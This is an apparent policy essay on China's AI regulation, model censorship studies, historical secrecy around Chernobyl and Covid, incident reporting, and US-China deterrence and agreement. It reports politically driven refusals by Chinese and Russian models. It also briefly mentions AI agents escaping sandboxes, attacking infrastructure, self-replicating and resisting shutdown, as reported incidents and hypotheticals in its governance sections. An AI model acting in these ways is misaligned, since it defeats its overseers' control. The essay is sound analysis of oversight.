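A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The CAC also sends its own teams to audit models. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that these teams focused on getting appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

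The register grew by almost 500 services in ten months. It held 748 generative AI services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) put the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps and functions built on filed models. Apps already online must display the model's name and filing number. Companies have learned how to pass the approval process, and it isn't stopping the industry, but it gives officials influence over companies that want to launch on time.

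### Filters, names and records

Under the 2024 standard, a provider should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and monitor what users type. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, a provider must suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. A company worried about malware might well adopt the same rule for users who repeatedly request it, so the rule's effect depends on which subjects are forbidden.

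Requiring users to identify themselves makes the filter more threatening. China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number, before letting them publish. Someone who obtained a provider's logs could then identify people who kept asking about the 1989 protests, and many users will guess this and not ask.

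Monitoring also produces data that officials can use for other purposes. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that during a 2025 campaign, platforms in Zhejiang province intercepted more than 25.5 million pieces of illegal information "and queries". The platforms were therefore policing what people asked as well as what they published. In 2026, large platforms expanded their databases for detecting manipulated faces and cloned voices, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, 2026). Such databases help protect people from fraud, but the police could also use stored faces and voices to identify a masked speaker in a protest video.

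### Keeping the risks secret

Governments have good reasons to hide some findings about AI, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to design a pathogen. But secrecy also protects officials and companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell why a particular finding was hidden.

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names and filing numbers of approved services but not their test results, so users can't find out whether an approved chatbot did well at refusing to help make bombs or at refusing to discuss Tibet.

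China's rules for ordinary software suggest how secrecy about AI risks could grow. Since 2021, companies have had two days to report a newly found flaw in their products to the industry ministry. The rules also bar people from sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If similar rules covered AI models, a Chinese researcher who found that a popular open model resisted shutdown might not be allowed to warn its users abroad.

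### What the campaigns removed

On 30 April 2025, the CAC launched a three-month campaign on AI-generated content, which Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* describes as having two phases. In a release of 20 June, which Jiang reported the same day, the CAC said that officials had cleaned up more than 960,000 pieces of "illegal and irregular information". This figure covers only the first phase, about seven weeks, as Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* confirms. Some accounts credit the campaign with removing 960,000 AI-generated items, but the release does not say that AI generated all of them.

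Even the corrected figure is hard to interpret, because local and national officials were evidently counting different things. Shanghai alone had already reported removing more than 820,000 posts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That would be 85% of the national total, and Zhejiang's 25.5 million is more than 26 times that total.

The release presented the campaign as a fight against deepfakes and missing labels. But a report from Beijing on the CAC's website, which Pan and Xu quote, praises companies such as 360 for getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". So the campaign also included political filtering, which readers of the English summary would not have known.

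The CAC ran a longer campaign in 2026. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a four-month campaign whose targets include "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI material with muddled logic or harmful values. The first phase removed over 14,000 AI products, more than six million pieces of information and nine open-source datasets (Wang, *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, 2026). The second removed another 5.61 million pieces of information.

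The cases that the CAC publicised from the second phase, reprinted on Xinhua's Chinese website, mostly involve harms that any government might want to stop. They include fake disaster footage, impersonation of public figures, violent cartoons aimed at children, and AI agents with sexual content. One group of accounts had rewritten classics such as *Journey to the West*. None of the cases involves a critic of the government, but the CAC chose which ones to publish. Biological weapons and loss of control do not appear in the published results from either phase.

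China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In July 2026 it introduced measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees these measures as a move from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based rules.

### What happens to the models

To measure how Chinese models handle politics, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages China had blocked. They put each question to nine models, four Chinese and five American, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

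When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time. A summary in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Some answers were worse than refusals, because a person who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

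Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than regulation. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the difference was small next to the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored Chinese training data was not the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank a good deal on the 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, but one model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference. They do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models dated from 2023, and companies have since replaced them all.

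Training data has some effect of its own. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, July 2026) reports audits in which commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A government that controls its media can therefore influence chatbots, perhaps including those made abroad, without any AI rule.

The best evidence for Russia comes from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Another AI model compared each of the 156,486 responses with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

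Only 3.3% of all responses were refusals, but two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Noels and colleagues plot each model's rate on heatmaps without giving numbers. Both Russian models often gave identical canned replies to different questions, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's own answer. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT offered a link to a search engine.

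The same study shows that counting refusals alone can mislead, because Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out points that most other models mentioned. This result is weak, since the researchers counted an omission only when at least 80% of models included the point, and models agreed that much on only nine of the 57 people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. No law required Google to do this, but companies in democracies also avoid political trouble.

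Researchers still need to distinguish censorship from caution when a model refuses a request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt and checking whether the model still refuses. If a model will explain how to book a hall for a wedding but not for a banned trade union, it is refusing because of the union rather than any danger in knowing how to book a hall.

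### Regime security or human wellbeing?

Bethany Allen, Nathan Attrill and Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) go further than these studies, claiming in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that the Chinese government defines AI safety in a way that puts regime security above human wellbeing.

Most of the evidence in the article concerns how the state uses AI. The article describes AI that helps draft indictments, prison cameras that monitor inmates' emotions, and government-backed language models for monitoring what people say in Uyghur and Tibetan. These are serious abuses, but a state could commit them under any definition of safety.

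The 2024 standard supports the claim more directly. It sets a minimum of 200 blocked keywords for each of the eight risks in the group headed by "core socialist values", and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. It sets no minimum for the other 14 risks, which include violations of privacy. The standard clearly gives more attention to the state's security than to the individual's, although the ranking is not purely political, since the first group also contains terrorism and obscenity.

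The best reply is that the same regulators also protect ordinary people. In 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity centre reported 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for illegally collecting personal data, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Shanghai's campaign targeted tools that undress people in photographs and clone voices without permission. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists internet fraud, cyberbullying and facial recognition among the authorities' other targets. These rules help a parent whose child appears in a fake nude image, regardless of who wrote them.

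ASPI's claim, though, is about which aim takes priority when two conflict. Fraud and child abuse rarely set the party against the public, but privacy does. Regulators punish a company for collecting too much data while expecting it to monitor every prompt for political offences, and the facial recognition rules let security forces identify people without permission. The reply shows that wellbeing has some weight in China's idea of AI safety, but not that it takes priority when it conflicts with the party's interests.

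Allen, Attrill and Ryan want democracies to make civil liberties a key element of AI safety, require companies to disclose hidden filters, and protect people who test models. Disclosure and protection for testers would also help address dangerous capabilities. Including civil liberties in the definition of AI safety is riskier, because Beijing could more easily dismiss a Western proposal for shutdown tests as an attack on its political system.

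### Six systems in six states

Democracies also build AI systems that help governments control people, usually in the name of public safety. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems across ten stages, from the first idea to current use. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

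| System | Where | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Police must log a reason for each search, but often write something vague |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Operators have wide discretion and little specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck, for welfare fraud | Amsterdam | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often; the city dropped it after bias audits |
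| Lavender, for military targets | Israel, used in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Police combine medical, location and other data to detain Uyghurs |
| Sfera, for metro payments | Moscow | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Weak checks on users, merged databases and exemptions for security bodies appeared in both democratic and non-democratic states, in different combinations. Moscow introduced its facial recognition system, Sfera, as a convenience for passengers, which suggests that a government can build such a system without a safety argument.

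The study can't show that regime type matters little. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, with only one from each country, and left the features that restrain such systems for later research. Any benefit from elections, courts and a free press would be expected to appear in those features. Their own cases suggest such a benefit. SlimmeCheck is the only system that officials formally dismantled, and outside evaluators worked with local governments on both SlimmeCheck and the British vans, while the pilot results for the Xinjiang platform have never been published. The scale of harm also differs, since mass detention is far more serious than a vague entry in an American search log. Israel's use of Lavender is a difficult case for the view that elections are enough, because Israel is a democracy and the people Lavender targeted had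 no vote there.

Autocracies probably also have a stronger motive than democracies to use the argument for political control. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest, but none of the six cases measures how often democratic police do the same.

### Telling a safety rule from political control

Democratic and non-democratic governments use similar tools, so advocates need to judge a rule by its contents and not by the country that wrote it. They can ask what harm the rule specifies, whom it protects, whether it binds the state, whether outsiders can check it, and whether anyone can appeal.

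The 2024 standard allows a fair comparison because it includes a rule about dangerous capabilities alongside its political rules. Under that rule, as translated by Wasil and Durgin, providers should be cautious with any AI that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

| Question | Clause on subverting state power | Clause on deception and self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does it name? | Speech that could weaken the political system | Specific abilities that could let AI escape control |
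| Whom does it protect? | Mainly the ruling party | Everyone, including the ruling party |
| Does it bind the state? | No, only providers of public services | No, only providers of public services |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, by questioning the models | Hardly, as it sets no test or threshold |
| Can anyone appeal? | A company can on paper, but the courts answer to the party | There is little to appeal, since it asks only for caution |

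The first two questions have sharply different answers for the two clauses, and those answers are enough to tell which clause is about safety. The clauses do about equally badly on the other three questions. A police force that ran a self-replicating model on its own network would break neither clause.

A sensible definition of harm therefore isn't enough. If China gave the capability clause legal force, officials could still exempt the security services, hide the results and threaten a company they disliked with a failed test. To be reliable protection, the clause would need a published test, inspectors who don't work for the developer or the ministry that promotes it, and written reasons that a company could challenge.

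Applying these questions takes some judgement. The test questions for a rule about biological weapons may have to stay secret, in which case a few security-cleared inspectors from outside the agency could replace public scrutiny. Democracies do not pass automatically either. The American framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in September, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude, although Anthropic could at least take the government to court.

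Advocates who take the national security argument to a non-democratic government have the most influence over which harms count as threats, because they can help write the list. They would do better to ask for protection against a short, closed list of AI capabilities, such as designing pathogens or evading shutdown, than against "AI threats to national security". Officials could still add dissent to the list, but they would have to do it in writing.

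## Would safety work run by security agencies make AI safer?

A list of dangerous AI capabilities is useful only if someone tests for them and reports the results to people who can fix the problems. In a non-democratic state, that work could easily go to a security agency, such as China's Ministry of State Security or Russia's FSB.

Supporters of this arrangement can argue that a centralised state imposes rules quickly and absorbs their cost, because no court or opposition party can delay it. Critics usually object that secrecy and fear stop bad news from reaching anyone who could act on it. A flawed nuclear reactor in the Soviet Union and a new virus in China offer a test of these arguments, because governments without free elections treated both dangers as matters of state security.

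### What the Soviet state knew about Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had control rods that operators lowered into the core to slow the nuclear reaction. Most rods had graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there could speed up before it slowed down. The core could also gain power as its cooling water boiled.

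By the time of a test that night, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. One of them pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later instruments signalled a runaway rise in power. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the UN nuclear agency's second report on the disaster, calls the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", though nobody may ever be certain what started the surge.

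Soviet engineers had found the flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. They proposed a new rod design and, until it was ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with such reactors that it intended to impose restrictions, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

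In an earlier accident, in November 1975, a reactor of the same type at Leningrad released radiation. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, but specialists who studied the accident understood that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute, which managed the science behind the reactor, said in 1976 that the design needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The people in charge of other plants did not learn the real causes of the accident.

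The KGB, the Soviet security service, had also been collecting reports of problems at Chernobyl. *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (Klockko, 1978) is a report to the service from its local chief. In August 1984, a KGB colonel passed on specialists' doubts about the reactors, including structural flaws that could lead to accidents and contamination (Turko, 1984). According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), the KGB reported the flaws it found to the Communist Party's governing bodies, but not to the responsible ministry or to specialists. Ukraine's security service released many of these files and has its own reasons to expose Soviet failings, but a Soviet commission working from technical documents reached similar conclusions about the design in 1991.

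Fear therefore did not stop bad news from reaching senior officials, because the secret police reported it to them. Bad news was much less likely to get from designers to reactor operators, though at least one warning probably did reach someone at Chernobyl. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the disaster, describes a letter of February 1984, two years before the explosion, in which Ignalina's operators reported the rod effect to Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and several plants, including Chernobyl.

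The warning led to nothing partly because no independent body could require a repair. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that was responsible for the reactor's design and also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. According to the IAEA, people who did receive the information also failed to grasp how serious it was. More openness might not have been enough without a regulator able to shut a reactor down.

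Within six weeks of the explosion, officials announced extra neutron absorbers, limits on withdrawing the rods and an increase in the minimum safety margin from 15 rods to 30. Engineers later added a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds, where the old rods had taken 18. This is good evidence that a centralised state can act quickly, but engineers had proposed some of the same measures years earlier.

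Soviet officials took longer to be honest about the causes. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting that the operators had broken the rules, but did not mention the flaw in the control rods. Moscow also looked for foreigners to blame, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chornobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021). The commission gave a fuller account of the reactor's design only in 1991.

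### A fire that Britain played down

For thirty years, Britain withheld its full report on a reactor fire. In October 1957 workers at Windscale, in north-west England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. They had been heating the core to release energy stored in its graphite, and their temperature sensors were badly placed for that task.

William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, completed an inquiry within weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary because he was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear secrets and feared the full report would make Britain look careless. The full report came out in January 1988.

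Windscale suggests that work on weapons encourages secrecy under any form of government. But Macmillan could not hide the fire itself. Within days officials had stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, and journalists and members of parliament were asking questions. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

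Britain never restarted either of Windscale's two plutonium reactors. In 1959 parliament passed a law that required commercial reactors to be licensed and led to the creation of a nuclear inspectorate. The law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

### The virus and the Biosecurity Law

By 27 December 2019, the Chinese company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome of a virus that was making people in Wuhan ill, and it alerted the city's officials. The National Health Commission then sent laboratories a confidential notice barring them from publishing on the virus without permission, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Other countries needed the virus's full sequence to develop tests. Three government laboratories had it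 by 3 January, but China released it only on 11 January, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays* reported.

Doctors also had reason to keep quiet. On 3 January police in Wuhan made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, sign a reprimand for warning colleagues in a private chat. Li died of the disease in February.

China had tried to prevent such delays. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it built an online system that let hospitals report unusual illnesses directly to Beijing. But The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials, who kept early cases out of the system.

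Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) reports that national officials knew enough to act by mid-January, when they ordered preparations but played down the danger in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the public notice of one internal teleconference left out key details, and that the person who leaked the memo feared retribution. The health commission responded that it had published information openly and promptly. Its head later said that a report of delay in sharing the genome "seriously goes against the facts", but Setopati noted that he did not address the specific findings.

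On 23 January the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Few democracies could have done that overnight, and the lockdown slowed the virus's spread within China. But the order came nearly four weeks after the company's warning. Secrecy had also weakened the state's own response. The Associated Press found that secret deals with companies had crippled testing in the early days.

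The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, made biological risk part of national security and gave the party's top security body the power to set policy. The law forbids concealing an outbreak or stopping others from reporting one. But it leaves the release of important information to official bodies and bans spreading false information, which is close to what the police had accused Li of doing.

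There is little evidence that disclosure improved as a result. In June 2021 China announced the first known human case of H10N3 bird flu within days of the diagnosis. But it had already reported some new flu strains promptly before the law, and the case was far less sensitive than the origins of Covid. On the search for those origins, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described closed laboratories, foreign scientists forced out and Chinese researchers barred from leaving the country. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said that China had still not shared hundreds of early viral sequences or details of safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan.

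Laboratories may have become safer since 2021, because the law requires approval and supervision for work on dangerous pathogens. There seem to be no public accident figures from before and after the law that would let outsiders check whether they have.

### AI in China's emergency plans

China has started to prepare for AI emergencies in a similar way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days after the plan's release, a Politburo session placed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention and food safety.

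In September 2025 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide to handling AI emergencies. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, suspend a service where necessary and notify regulators of significant incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says the guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, at four levels of severity. One example at the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guide does not mention loss of control over AI.

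It grades incidents by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the social harm. Suppose an AI agent under test in Shenzhen copied itself to an outside server and its developers deleted the copy within an hour. The incident would rank low, if it counted at all, because it did almost no harm by those three measures, just as the discovery at Ignalina in 1983 had hurt nobody.

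TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the CAC's guidance, pays more attention to this kind of danger. Its preface warns that AI may improve itself beyond what people can predict and control, and an appendix covers the risks of agents. The framework is guidance, like its two earlier versions.

### Who would find out about a dangerous model?

California offers a democratic comparison. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

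| | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers or firms they hire must test public chatbots, mainly for content; the CAC and state-linked bodies also test | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Who publishes | Developers may; state-linked testers often leave out the models' names | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments |
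| Who hears about incidents | Regulators | The state's emergency office |
| Who protects whistleblowers | The authorities, under a general duty to protect people who report cyber offences | The courts, under a ban on punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers |

China requires faster incident reporting than California does. Its rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. California gives AI developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

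California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so the duty to report might not have applied.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage severe risks, so it may not cover an ordinary engineer who discovers one. A Chinese engineer can report an offence to the authorities, who are supposed to keep the engineer's name confidential. But if the authorities ignore the danger and the engineer goes to a foreign newspaper, prosecutors could call it a leak of state secrets.

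State-linked testers in China have reported worrying results but withheld many of the details. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Most of its results do not name the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The academy reported, for example, that harmful output from one Chinese model rose by 200% under attack, but a bank choosing a model cannot use that warning without knowing which model was tested.

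The academy does test for more than hallucination. Jeffrey Ding acknowledged in the same newsletter that he had missed its assessments of coding models, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that it added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026. But Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) of frontier models. According to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan that Ding cites, the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

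Companies have been quiet too. DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risks but did not publish the tests, and outsiders did not learn when it ran them or what they covered. Chang and Hsiao explain in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that a model with known risks has trouble winning over Chinese regulators and investors. American companies, by contrast, use risk reports to help raise money.

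Of the 31 Chinese model releases with published safety results, only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the other releases were probably weak models with little to test, and companies may have tested privately.

The greater openness that Chinese companies showed in the autumn has continued. In early December DeepSeek published a policy on managing severe risks. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed that its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes, escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the party-run Global Times, presented both as signs of responsibility. Companies can evidently admit to alarming results without losing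 official approval. But MiniMax will offer the restricted capabilities only to selected research institutions in China, so foreign researchers will find it hard to check them.

Court rulings may influence what companies disclose. The Supreme People's Court has said that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and under an official commentary the expected level of care rises as systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A company might test more thoroughly to show that it took care, but it might also hide a bad result that would prove it knew of the danger.

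Outsiders can download and test any Chinese model whose weights are public, whether or not the company publishes its own results. Foreign engineers had no comparable way to test Soviet reactors. METR, an American evaluator, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as the leading models of late 2024. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published tests of three DeepSeek models and called their security flaws a possible risk to national security, according to NIST, its parent agency.

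Americans still depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading American companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

### Where security agencies would help, and where they would hide problems

Protecting model weights from theft is the best job to give a security agency. Thieves can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and counter-intelligence officers know how foreign spies recruit staff and break into networks. A company can keep its defences against theft secret without hiding flaws in the model. Security agencies can also help with tests that need classified knowledge. For instance, the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

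Keeping weights secret, however, makes independent testing harder. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu gave safety as a reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, apparently a first for a Chinese laboratory. If Beijing required all companies to keep their strongest models closed, METR could no longer test them without permission. An agency that closes the weights would need to give access to at least a few testers from outside the company and the government.

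Security agencies are poorly suited to investigate systems that their own government built or relies on. The Soviet regulator spent years inside the ministry it was meant to supervise. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser chairs the leading AI company, so a warning about its models would go to someone who could lose a great deal from it.

Security agencies may also look for the wrong cause. LB.ua writes that the KGB looked for enemies first, but when a model resists shutdown because of its training, there is no enemy to find. Some Chinese security analysts do see this danger. Concordia AI reports that Li Yan, who works at a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, named loss of control over advanced AI as one of two global dangers.

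An agency would do more good if it had to share what it learned. If it found that a common training method made models resist shutdown, it should within days tell every laboratory that uses the method, even if the details stay classified. An autocrat could order this faster than a democracy could pass a law, and doing so would not weaken the autocrat's hold on power.

Making staff feel safe reporting a near miss would be harder. A ruler can forbid retaliation and set up a direct line to the capital, but engineers will remember what happened to the last person who raised an alarm. Wuhan's hospitals had a direct line to Beijing in December 2019, but it did not ensure that the first COVID-19 cases were reported promptly.

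## Does national framing help or hinder agreement between rival states?

A Chinese agency can order every laboratory in China to abandon a dangerous training method, but it cannot give that order to OpenAI. An American model that escaped human control could harm China too, so a government that takes the danger seriously needs its rivals to act as well.

### Agreement without goodwill

One argument that national framing helps is that it relies on self-interest. A ruler who doesn't care about foreigners may ignore an appeal on behalf of humanity but still respond to an appeal to national survival, which only requires wanting the country, or the regime, to last. In the earlier worked example, an autocrat rejected shutdown tests for one country alone but, with no more goodwill toward rivals than before, adopted them once those rivals did the same.

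Enemies have made such bargains before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared that a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war. They went on competing in almost everything else.

Both governments feared the weapons as well as the enemy who held them. With AI, a government may have only one of these fears. Fear of an American superintelligence gives Chinese leaders a reason to build one first, while fear of any superintelligence, including their own, gives them a reason to trade limits with Washington. National framing helps agreement only to the extent that it makes leaders fear the technology itself.

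### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restraining rivals more through threats than promises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

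Suppose China is close to building an AI system that could give it lasting military dominance. If Chinese engineers lose control of the system, every country is in danger. If they keep control, the United States is at China's mercy. Washington has a reason to stop the project in either case, and Beijing would have the same reason if the positions were reversed. Each side can therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project by secretly degrading a training run, attacking a data centre's computers or damaging the building. If both threats are credible, neither side tries to build such a system.

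Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that may be harmless, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. Laboratories in rival states regularly train more capable models, and no obvious line separates the next model from a bid for dominance. A government that has to choose a threshold could therefore sabotage ordinary products or act too late.

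A state that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also has to know what its rival is doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. A government that expects sabotage will want to hide its projects or spread them over many sites, and it can do this more easily if there is no free press. Both responses defeat the transparency that MAIM requires.

A president who bombs a Chinese data centre risks war with a nuclear power. A cyberattack is less provocative, but it may delay the project by only a few weeks, and China may cut safety tests to make up the time.

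Defenders of MAIM can answer that even an uncertain threat makes leaders cautious, and that rivals will spy on each other's AI projects anyway, so they should agree on some rules. That is reasonable, but it means rivals still need an agreement, because Washington can't see inside China's data centres by threatening to attack them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, which is in Beijing's interest too. But they hope to "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront". A Chinese official could conclude that their strategy accepts sabotage as a check on China while helping America to stay ahead.

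### When safety sounds like strategy

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a summer 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that national framing hinders agreement. It mainly criticizes Anthropic, which it says merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that American laboratories should keep a decisive advantage over China. The essay calls this combination "analytically unstable".

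Better evidence that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm strengthens the case in Washington for keeping it from China. But American controls give Beijing more reason to regard American laboratories as part of a national security project, and to treat any safety standard they propose as a way of shutting China out. Both governments then hedge and pull their laboratories closer to the state. American leadership may also suffer, because foreign customers who see Washington interfering with model releases have more reason to choose open Chinese models.

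Anthropic's Mythos model shows why Beijing might think this way. The company withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. According to The Cairo Review, reports in June suggested that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether Anthropic's caution was protecting everyone or mainly the United States.

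A person can sincerely hold both of Anthropic's claims, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety tests, whereas two equally advanced countries might skip them. But a rival cannot check that sincerity, and it would have to accept second place during the tests.

### The slowdown dispute

Events in September 2026 tested both cases. In a setback for cooperation, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), as the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan recounted on the technology site Huxiu. The same month, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call.

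China's foreign ministry dismissed the best-known American proposal for reducing the danger from AI as "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called it a Cold War tactic. Rao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that this came just as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was warning in an essay that AI endangered China. Chinese officials had accepted that AI was a security problem and still rejected the proposal.

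Other explanations account for Beijing's rejection as well as the Cairo Review's argument does. A slowdown would have favored the leading companies, so a country slightly behind might have refused it however Amodei presented it. Trump also rejected it, and he had no reason to suspect an American plot against China. Amodei had no authority to offer anything, so Beijing could dismiss his proposal without consequence. It has not yet had to respond to an American president's offer to limit American laboratories if China limits its own.

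### What Trump and Xi agreed

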